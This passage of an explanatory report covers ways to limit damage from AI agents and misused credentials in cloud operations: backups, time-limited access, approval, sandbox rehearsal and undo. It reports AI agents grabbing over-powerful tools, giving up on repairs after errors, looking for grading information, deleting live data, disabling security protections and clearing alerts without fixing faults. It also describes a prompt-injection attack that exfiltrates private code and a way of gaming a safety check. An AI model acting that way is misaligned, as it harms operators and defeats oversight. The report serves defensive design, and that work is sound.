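Two days may be too short. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so the delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company that closed for the weekend might not have found out until Monday. A longer delay would use more storage, and it would be a problem when deletion is the repair, such as when a company must delete personal data it should never have collected. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes an alternative in which the host takes a snapshot before deleting a volume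 and deletes the snapshot later.

Delayed deletion also protects against only one way of destroying data. docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes a customer who lost the contents of a production database to a command run inside the database. The volume was intact, so Railway had no deletion to cancel, and the customer had not set up backups. The customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, but was told on Railway's forum that those safeguards did not cover commands run inside a database.

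A recent backup would have helped, provided that the same command or credential could not also destroy it. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while depending on credentials "whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path". Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists a command for deleting a backup, and anyone with an account token can run any command available to its owner. Railway's documentation also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. To be protected if an account token is misused, a customer therefore needs a copy that the token can't be used to delete. Railway's off-site backups may have included such a copy, since at least one backup of PocketOS's data survived even though the token used in the deletion had full access to the account.

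The host can lose access as well. On 20 May 2026 Google Cloud took Railway offline by blocking its account, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). During such a block, a second copy under the same Google account might also be out of reach. A copy with another provider would still be available, but the customer would have to pay for it and protect another set of credentials.

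Production systems still need some access to a separate store so they can send new backups to it. A token that permits adding backups but not changing or deleting them is enough. An intruder with that token could add corrupt backups but could not damage the good ones. The good ones would still expire, so if the corruption went unnoticed for three months under a schedule like Railway's, only corrupt backups would remain. Railway lets customers lock a backup so that it doesn't expire, which would preserve one good copy unless someone with permission deleted it.

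## Temporary access for people and AI agents

Crane's token at PocketOS could delete a database on a day when nobody was using the token to manage web domains. Just-in-time access prevents this by limiting how long a permission is available, while capability tokens mainly limit what the permission covers.

### From request to expiry

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a typical system. Suppose an engineer occasionally has to repair a company's billing database.

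1. An administrator sets up an entitlement in advance. It specifies who may ask for access, which role they can receive, how long they can hold it and whether anyone has to approve.
2. When the database fails, the engineer requests the role for a certain time and gives a reason if the entitlement requires one.
3. Approvers accept or refuse the request. A company can require two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each.
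4. The service adds the role to the engineer's account. Other systems issue a short-lived credential instead. GitHub, for instance, can give an app a token that works for one hour in named repositories.
5. When the time runs out, the service removes the role. The engineer can also give it up early.
6. The service keeps a log, so an auditor can later check who had access, when, why and with whose approval.

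An AI agent can go through the same steps. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a permanent identity with a named human owner and making only its extra permissions temporary. It also describes how agents end up with too much access when a team gives an agent permission to read, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader write access than intended. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

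### What a time limit changes

If the engineer repairs the database 30 times a year and needs an hour each time, the role is active for 30 hours a year instead of 8,760. An intruder who briefly gets into the engineer's account at a random moment has about a 1 in 290 chance of finding the role active.

An intruder who keeps control of the account can request the role. Microsoft's equivalent service makes users verify their identity before activating a role, but only once per session, so someone who hijacks a verified session might not face the check. Companies can add an approval step, but Google Cloud suggests letting selected emergency responders skip it, and it also lets AI agents activate their own roles for automated tasks. In those cases, the role's expiry and the log are the main remaining protections.

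Just-in-time access works well for permissions that people rarely use. In the cloud accounts covered by a 2023 Microsoft report, 99% of permissions went unused. With just-in-time access, an organisation doesn't have to decide which of these it might need. Google Cloud suggests replacing an excessive permanent role with one that its holder can request, so that it is still available for an unexpected repair.

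While temporary access lasts, its holder can do everything the role permits. An administrator with one hour of access can delete the database in the first minute, or create a second account that still works after the hour ends. Preventing this requires a narrower role. Google Cloud lets people request a subset of the roles and resources in their entitlement. Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* describes an option to activate a weaker role than the one the user is eligible for, if that is enough for the task.

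Withdrawing access also takes time. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes two minutes to reach the whole system and can take seven minutes or more. Changes to group membership can take hours. In Microsoft's service, users can't give up a role in the first five minutes after receiving it, and an application that has stored a user's role may keep admitting that user after the role ends.

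### Elastic least privilege

An AI agent may need different permissions at each step of a task, too many for a person to approve one by one. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", in which an agent pays for extra access by the minute from a limited budget. A service outside the agent, called the issuer, grants the access and keeps the accounts. Three limits apply:

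- The **baseline** is the access the agent always has, at no cost.
- The **envelope** is the most it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- The **ceiling** is a set of operations and combinations that the organisation's security staff forbid, whatever the agent can afford.

One ceiling rule forbids combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel for sending data out or changing things elsewhere. The issuer counts everything the agent has had access to during a session, because the agent may remember what it read. An agent that has read private code therefore can't give up that access and then publish the code.

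Each grant of extra access is a lease with a time limit. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a weight, w, of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or permissions. A lease can last at most L/w minutes, where L is a constant. If L is 60, an agent can hold read access for up to 60 minutes, write access for up to 20 and administrative access for up to about 6.7.

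The cost per minute, ρ, is

ρ = s × Σ hᵢwᵢ

The sum covers every lease the agent holds. The stiffness multiplier, s, rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. With one of the three properties present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The ceiling forbids the third. Because s multiplies the whole sum, one risky addition raises the charge for everything the agent already holds. The hardening factor, h, raises the charge for repeated requests. It starts at 1 and, in the proposal's example, each earlier request adds at most 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes.

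The example budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. When it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra access. If the agent can't afford a request, the issuer asks the owner, who can approve a top-up. The budget limits the agent's total exposure. If e is the combined weight of the extra access it holds at a given moment, then between times t₀ and t₁

∫ e dt ≤ b + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ

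Here b is the budget at t₀, r is the refill rate and Δ is the total of any top-ups. An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 weighted minutes in an hour, equivalent to write access to five repositories for the whole hour.

The bound holds whatever the agent does, apart from short delays in withdrawing access, as long as all the agent's access comes through the issuer. A stray token like the one at PocketOS would break that condition. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier scheme for human users has the same bound. Their main addition is to show the agent the cost of each option and of its unused access, so that it can choose a cheaper tool or give access back.

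### The price of fixing a build

In Parkinson and colleagues' main example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read the repository's public issues, which are untrusted text, so stiffness starts at 1.5. Because the repository is public, write access adds an outside channel and raises stiffness to 3. The table compares reading first with requesting both kinds of access at the start.

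| Plan | Access held | Time | Cost per minute | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read first | Read | 6 minutes | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| Read first, continued | Read and write | 6 minutes | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| Both at the outset | Read and write | 20 minutes | 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 | 240 |

Reading first incurs 93 units in total instead of 240. The 1.22 is the hardening caused by the read request six minutes earlier. About two-thirds of the reduction comes from giving access back early, because an agent that took both kinds of access at the outset and released them after 12 minutes would incur 144 units. These numbers come from a short simulation. Parkinson and colleagues chose its parameters and agent behaviour to illustrate the model, and they say it is not an empirical result.

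The simulation also includes an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public issue tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the rate at which it uses up its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight. The ceiling prevents publication throughout, but the agent has had between 11 and 18 minutes to read each repository. Parkinson and colleagues concede that their bound limits exposure rather than harm, since disclosing data can take seconds.

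### Agents that choose more power than they need

The savings in the build example depend on an agent that prefers cheaper access. Parkinson and colleagues cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that many agents do not choose the least powerful tool that would work. The study used 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, before they worked. The researchers recorded how often an agent used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one to try. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

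AI agents were much more likely to use a powerful tool too early after encountering errors. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks. It chose the powerful tool first in only 5 of them, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This is a bad sign for repair work, because tools often return errors during an outage. Tasks involving cloud services and other infrastructure also had some of the highest rates of using powerful tools too early.

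In a follow-up, some of the researchers behind the elastic proposal tested whether information alone would help. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the 544 tasks on eight models and added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But in many of the other tasks it tried each narrow tool only once before using a powerful one, although a second attempt with any of them would have worked. When the researchers also instructed it to prefer minimal privilege and to retry, the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

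An agent that avoids powerful tools isn't necessarily useful. Without the added information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually stopped after the errors and reported them. In a real outage this would be safe, but somebody else would have to make the repair.

The exact rates are uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B chose a powerful tool too early in 55.9% of tasks in the original study and 12.9% in the follow-up. Both studies used simulated tools, and at least Anthropic had released newer models by the time of the follow-up. The follow-up tested only labels, so it can't show how agents would behave with leases and a budget that runs out.

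### A repair that needs administrative access

Even an agent that responds to prices could do great damage during a short lease. Suppose a repair requires administrative access to a company's cloud storage, including permission to delete volumes. The ceiling in Parkinson and colleagues' example forbids both administrative changes and deletion, so the company would have to relax it before the agent could make the repair.

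With a weight of 9, the longest lease is 60/9 minutes, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If the session already includes untrusted text and an outside channel, the access uses 27 units a minute, so the full lease uses 180, well within a budget of 600. At nine seconds per volume, the speed of the PocketOS deletion, the agent could delete 44 volumes before the lease ended. An agent that deleted one volume and gave up its access after nine seconds would use about 4 units, compared with 93 for the careful build fix.

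Shorter leases don't solve this. If L were 1 minute instead of 60, an administrative lease would last 6.7 seconds, which is still long enough to send one command but too short for most repairs. The agent could also read for only a minute at a time. The issuer would need credentials that expire automatically, because Google Cloud usually takes two minutes to withdraw a role, much longer than the lease would last.

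Operations like this therefore need approval for each use, so that the approver, not the agent, decides which volume to delete. For access whose misuse can't be undone, Parkinson and colleagues recommend either approving each use or including the access in the ceiling. Microsoft advises extra approval for deletion, data export and changes to permissions. An agent could still use ordinary leases to inspect the volumes and restart the database, so an approver would see one request instead of dozens.

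### How carefully people read approval requests

A person who approves a deletion without reading the request provides no protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure is widely quoted on approval fatigue, but Anthropic gives no sample size, period or method for it. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

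Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later, more informative experiment. In it, 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

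Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

The testers may have been less careful than engineers working on their own systems, and Anthropic was arguing for auto mode. In an earlier test, auto mode's AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

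That advice makes sense if such requests are rare and specific enough for people to take seriously. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have disliked many of those plans without thinking them dangerous, but they were probably reading them. People may also turn requests off if they get too many. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

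Parkinson and colleagues recommend explaining a request with facts that the issuer holds, because a malicious instruction could control the agent's own explanation. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's messages from auto mode's reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something.

### Approval during an outage

Engineers handling an outage want approval within minutes, perhaps at night. One Google team estimated that approval takes about a minute, but other figures are scarce. Microsoft and Google Cloud both give approvers 24 hours before a request lapses, but this limit doesn't show how long people usually wait.

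Two outages at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, show that access controls can delay repairs. The first, in November 2025, lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second, in December, about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that in both cases the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem, but it doesn't estimate how much time this added.

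Research on approving code changes offers indirect evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company where AI tools had greatly increased the amount of new code. At the peak, the slowest tenth of the changes that received a substantive human review took at least about 114 hours to complete. The share of changes receiving such a review fell from about 48% to 21%. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that approval by people outside the team slowed delivery but found no evidence that it reduced the number of failed changes. These results concern planned work, and urgent access requests may be answered much faster.

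Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous requests the approver catches. Suppose an outage costs $10,000 a minute and approval takes five minutes, so the delay costs $50,000. Suppose also that a destructive command would cost $20 million. An approver who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands is then worth waiting for only if more than about 1.8% of requests are dangerous. For a reviewer that catches 89%, the threshold is about 0.3%. The costs are invented, but they suggest reserving approval for operations that could do great and lasting damage.

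Some companies waive approval at the times when getting it would take longest. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes a system in which a colleague or manager must approve access during business hours, but staff get full access without approval during on-call hours. This avoids waking a second person, but an intruder with an on-call engineer's account can get the same access by waiting until on-call hours begin.

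Google Cloud lets engineers request access up to seven days ahead, such as for an on-call shift, so approvers can decide before anything breaks. But the engineer then has that access for the whole shift instead of for one repair. Google Cloud also lets an AI agent or other software approve requests after checking that a matching support ticket exists. Automated approval is fast, but an intruder may be able to create the ticket.

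After its outages, Cloudflare expanded its emergency "break-glass" access, which had been limited to a handful of people and a few tools. By May 2026, it had created backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff had taken part in a drill. More engineers can now start a repair when the normal login system fails, but there are also more accounts an intruder could use to reach the emergency routes.

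## Testing and undoing repairs made by AI agents

A person who approves a repair has to predict its effects. Some research systems instead let an AI agent choose and make repairs, but test each one on a simulated copy first or undo it if it makes things worse.

### Keeping a change only if the system is no worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that repair cloud services without human help. The agents work on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A mitigation agent can change the system, and an undo agent can reverse those changes.

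STRATUS scores how bad a fault is with a severity measure, μ:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments (such as a maximum response time), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each matters. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Each repair plan runs as a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole:

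1. The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. If severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Every transaction therefore ends at the same severity or lower, or back where it began. It follows that no series of transactions can end with the system worse than when the agents found the fault. The paper illustrates this with invented severities:

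| Repair plan | Severity during the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept, severity 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept, severity 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, severity 15 |

Many repairs make things worse before they make them better, so a rule that checked severity after every command would have stopped the first two plans. But customers are still affected while things are worse. The guarantee covers only the states between transactions, so an agent could cause a brief outage in every failed attempt without violating it. The 20-command limit keeps each attempt short, but the guarantee doesn't limit the number of attempts.

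Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They attribute this to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try something else.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if one agent at a time changes the system. A lock enforces this among STRATUS's own agents, but an engineer or another automated system could change the same settings during a transaction.

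Undo also has to restore the earlier state exactly. STRATUS rejects any command it cannot reverse, and it makes some destructive commands reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It records its changes and reverses them starting with the latest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still impractical for some changes, including those to an application's own data or to outside systems. Their rules may also miss some destructive commands.

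The severity measure counts alerts, broken commitments and unhealthy machines, but not lost data or weakened security. If an agent switched off a security check that was blocking a program, the alerts might clear and STRATUS would keep the change. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *SREGym* that restarting programs in a loop could "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

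### Rehearsing a repair in a sandbox

Google's repair agents already make a dry run before acting. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed and tested GuardedAct, which rehearses a repair to decide whether it needs a person's approval. A language model receives a diagnosis, recent measurements and a map of service dependencies, then proposes a ranked list of repairs of five permitted kinds: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests and rolling back a configuration change.

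GuardedAct tries each proposal in a sandbox, an isolated environment containing simplified copies of the services. The copies replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulator estimates the effects of the repair over the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The blast radius of a repair *a* is

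B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s|a)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the target on the dependency map. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of the simulated time the service spends degraded. Suppose that in a 60-second simulation, a restart degrades a service with weight 0.8 for 15 seconds and one with weight 0.4 for 30 seconds. The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4.

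GuardedAct combines this with a reversibility score, r, to calculate its confidence in a rollback:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. Cai and colleagues set r for each kind of repair from 30 past recoveries they had labelled by hand. If RC is at least 0.6, the repair runs automatically; otherwise, it goes to a person. The last column below follows from the formula.

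| Repair | Reversibility, r | Runs automatically if its blast radius is |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |
| Rate limit | 0.45 | At most 73% of the largest |
| Traffic shift | 0.30 | At most 57% of the largest |
| Drain | 0.20 | At most 50% of the largest |
| Restart | 0.10 | At most 44% of the largest |

A configuration rollback always passes, no matter how much damage the sandbox predicts. This is a weakness because a rollback can spread a fault, as one did at Knight Capital.

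Another problem is that an agent could get a restart past the check by adding a worse repair to its list, because the check compares each repair with the most damaging one proposed. The restart above scores 0.55 and goes to a person if the most damaging proposal has a blast radius of 0.8, but it scores 0.64 and runs automatically if that blast radius is 1.0. Comparing every repair with a fixed maximum would prevent this.

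### What the GuardedAct trials found

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network with 30 running components. They created five faults: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unreliable network link. They ran each fault 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a language model that acted immediately, a fixed list of instructions for each fault, and a language model limited to the five kinds of repair but without a sandbox.

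| Result | Unrestricted model | Fixed instructions | Five repairs only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks when needed | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

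More than half of the reduction in collateral damage came with limiting the agent to five kinds of repair, which is ordinary permission scoping. This limit cut the share of healthy services degraded from 25.6% to 14.2%, and the rest of GuardedAct cut it to 5.2%. The recovery rate was also higher with this limit, though a list of five repairs might do worse against a wider range of faults.

One in ten rollbacks still failed under GuardedAct. STRATUS is a different system, but its guarantee assumes that undo always works, so the guarantee would not hold if its rollbacks failed at a similar rate.

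Cai and colleagues don't report how many safe repairs GuardedAct sent to a person, but their tests of other thresholds suggest there were many. With the threshold at 0.3, GuardedAct sent 5% of actions to people and 94% of trials recovered, but the harm rate was 12%. At 0.9, it sent 80% of actions to people and the harm rate fell below 2%, but only 65% of trials recovered. Since the faults were the same, the stricter setting probably held back many repairs that would have worked.

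Loosening the confidence check to 0.3 increased recovery, but removing it entirely reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. This may be because the check at 0.3 still catches the few repairs that cause new failures. Under the formula, that setting stops any restart whose blast radius is more than 78% of the largest.

The rehearsal added about eight seconds per action, a short delay in most outages. Its accuracy is a bigger concern, because replayed measurements can't reproduce everything that happens in a live system and the dependency map may be incomplete. If the diagnosis identifies the wrong service, a useless repair can look harmless in the sandbox and then run automatically.

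### Acting alone only on reversible measures

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system for responding to intruders who move through a company's network with stolen accounts. The system sorts its actions into fixed categories. It can gather information freely, and it can take reversible measures by itself, such as quarantining a mailbox, after another AI model has checked the evidence. A person must approve anything irreversible or especially disruptive, such as wiping data or disconnecting a computer. The paper isn't entirely consistent, because elsewhere it requires a person's approval for every infrastructure change.

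With fixed categories, an agent can't make one action look safer by proposing a worse one, as it can in GuardedAct. But somebody has to classify the actions sensibly. A disconnected computer is easy to reconnect, yet SENTINEL-RL puts disconnection in its most restricted category. This is reasonable if the computer runs something important, since reconnecting it doesn't recover the work lost while it was disconnected.

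In tests on eight days of recorded network activity, SENTINEL-RL found 87% of the intrusions, and 91% of its reports were correct. It took a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning to a recommendation. If it acted on every report, about 9 in 100 measures would affect innocent users, so being able to reverse them quickly would matter. But recorded data can't show whether a measure would have stopped the intruder or how much it would have disrupted staff.

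### How often agents succeed and cause damage

SREGym tests AI agents on 90 faults in live systems, ranging from a wrong network port to a failing disk. It checks whether the agent has removed the fault and the service is healthy. Clark and colleagues also repeated the test with "noise", brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. The last column shows results without noise for 13 faults of kinds that earlier tests lacked.

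| Agent and model | All faults repaired | All faults, with noise | New kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 59.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 12.8% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's top result to undoing and retrying. In noisy systems, however, its success rate fell sharply, while Claude Code's did not, even though both used the same model. Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS often ran out of time in these systems. Its severity rule may also mistake a good repair for a harmful one when an unrelated alert starts during the repair.

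After misdiagnosing a fault, agents still repaired it in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. In the runs without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. Undo makes this trial and error less dangerous.

SREGym doesn't measure new damage, but *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly does. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, such as recovering a database, with three attempts at each. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 77.8% of attempts, and the worst did so in 33.3%. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart. A rule like STRATUS's, which checks severity as soon as the commands finish, could keep a repair that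 disappears at the next restart.

An AI reviewer examined the agents' recorded commands and flagged 27 of 16,511 as risky. In 22 of these, the agent was looking for information about how it would be graded. In the other five, which were more dangerous to the systems, agents deleted live copies of data, wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group, and switched off a security protection across seven machines to get past a single faulty rule. These five commands occurred in at most 1% of the 515 recorded attempts, but the true rate could be higher because some logs were missing and the review may have been incomplete.

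Some of the damage came from commands that looked like harmless diagnosis. With 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent opened a damaged database before copying its log of recent changes, which could make the database program discard data needed for the recovery. Working on a copy would have avoided this. In another task, some agents fixed a server's identity records but made a neighbouring server unreachable.

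The share of risky commands in InfraBench is not directly comparable to the much larger share of healthy services, 25.6%, that an unrestricted model degraded in the GuardedAct trials, because the first figure counts suspicious commands and the second counts affected services. Both come from test systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI agents that run networks and cloud services, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for the safety of agents that make changes. Production evidence is scarce in cloud reliability research generally. Among the studies whose testing method Balasubramanian (2026) could determine in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, only 15.8% used production data or a production system.

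### How much repair work is reversible

Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft's incidents gives a rough idea of how many real repairs an agent could make if it were allowed to make only reversible changes. The shares below are of all the serious incidents they examined. The judgements about reversibility are estimates based on the kind of repair.

| How engineers ended the incident | Share | Reversible? |
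|---|---|---|
| Rolling back software | 8.9% | Usually |
| Rolling back configuration | 6.3% | Usually |
| Other configuration changes | 13.0% | Usually |
| Adding capacity | 6.3% | Yes |
| Moving traffic | 2.7% | Yes |
| Changing code | 7.6% | Usually |
| Restarting or rebuilding | 3.1% | Not if it loses data held in memory |
| Improvised fixes | 22.4% | Depends on the fix |

Microsoft's engineers used repairs that are usually reversible in about 64% of the incidents they handled, which is 44.8% of all incidents. They used restarts in another 4% of the incidents they handled and improvised fixes in the remaining 32%.

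GuardedAct's list is much narrower. Configuration rollbacks, restarts and traffic moves account for only about 17% of the incidents engineers handled, though some improvised fixes were also rate limits. STRATUS could attempt more, because it accepts any command it can reverse, even if nobody has listed the repair in advance. Many improvised fixes could qualify, since it is easy to unblock a user or raise a request limit again. This flexibility would matter even more in Microsoft's other cloud services, where improvised fixes are more common.

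A reversible change can still do lasting harm. A code change that engineers can remove in a minute may already have corrupted thousands of records.

### Where undo fails

Undoing a repair can't make disclosed data private again. If an agent gives a supplier access to a service's logs to help diagnose a problem, withdrawing the access doesn't erase any copies the supplier has made. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a customer's medical history.

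Getting a payment back usually depends on the recipient or on someone with power over the recipient's account. Physical effects can outlast the change that caused them. Closing a circuit breaker restores power, but a factory may already have had to throw away a half-finished batch. Deleted data can be restored only if a separate backup survives.

Undoing a repair can erase useful changes made later, even when it restores the old state perfectly. Suppose an agent edits a service's settings at 14:00, and at 14:10 an engineer edits the same file to block an attacker. If the agent's change proves faulty at 14:20, restoring the file from before 14:00 also removes the engineer's block. *DART* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from failed steps, concludes that saved checkpoints are not enough when later work has to survive. The system it proposes also checks whether a rollback is compatible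 with that work. In the example, reversing only the agent's edit would be safer, but this is possible only if the two edits don't conflict.

These limits matter most if an attacker controls the agent and deliberately chooses irreversible actions. STRATUS's severity measure wouldn't register an agent copying customer records to an outside server, because the service would stay healthy.

### Who controls the undo

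An undo mechanism needs permission to write to whatever it restores. If a repair agent could edit the saved states, it could use the undo to write arbitrary changes to anything the mechanism can restore. A component that the agent can't control must therefore hold both the saved states and the permission to restore them.

STRATUS only partly achieves this. A separate undo agent works through the list of changes, but in the paper's formal description, the mitigation agent records the starting state, judges whether severity has risen and tells the undo agent when to act. This is adequate for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but a manipulated one could declare a harmful change successful. A separate monitor could measure severity and trigger the undo instead. Chen and colleagues are also exploring whether a language model could choose which changes to undo. This might preserve more useful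 work, but it would make the undo component easier to mislead.

SENTINEL-RL gives the agent even more influence by requiring it to write a rollback script for every action it proposes. The script goes into the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. A manipulated agent could hide a harmful command in the script for the analyst to run. It would be safer for the system to build the script from a fixed template for each kind of action, with the agent supplying only the target.

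A separate undo component is also attractive to attackers, because it needs write access to everything it might have to restore. Its designers can limit the danger by making it accept only the number of a past transaction and restore the state saved for that transaction. An attacker who can only send it requests could then return the system to earlier states but not create new ones. Old software may lack later security fixes, so the component should also refuse to restore states older than a set age unless a person approves.
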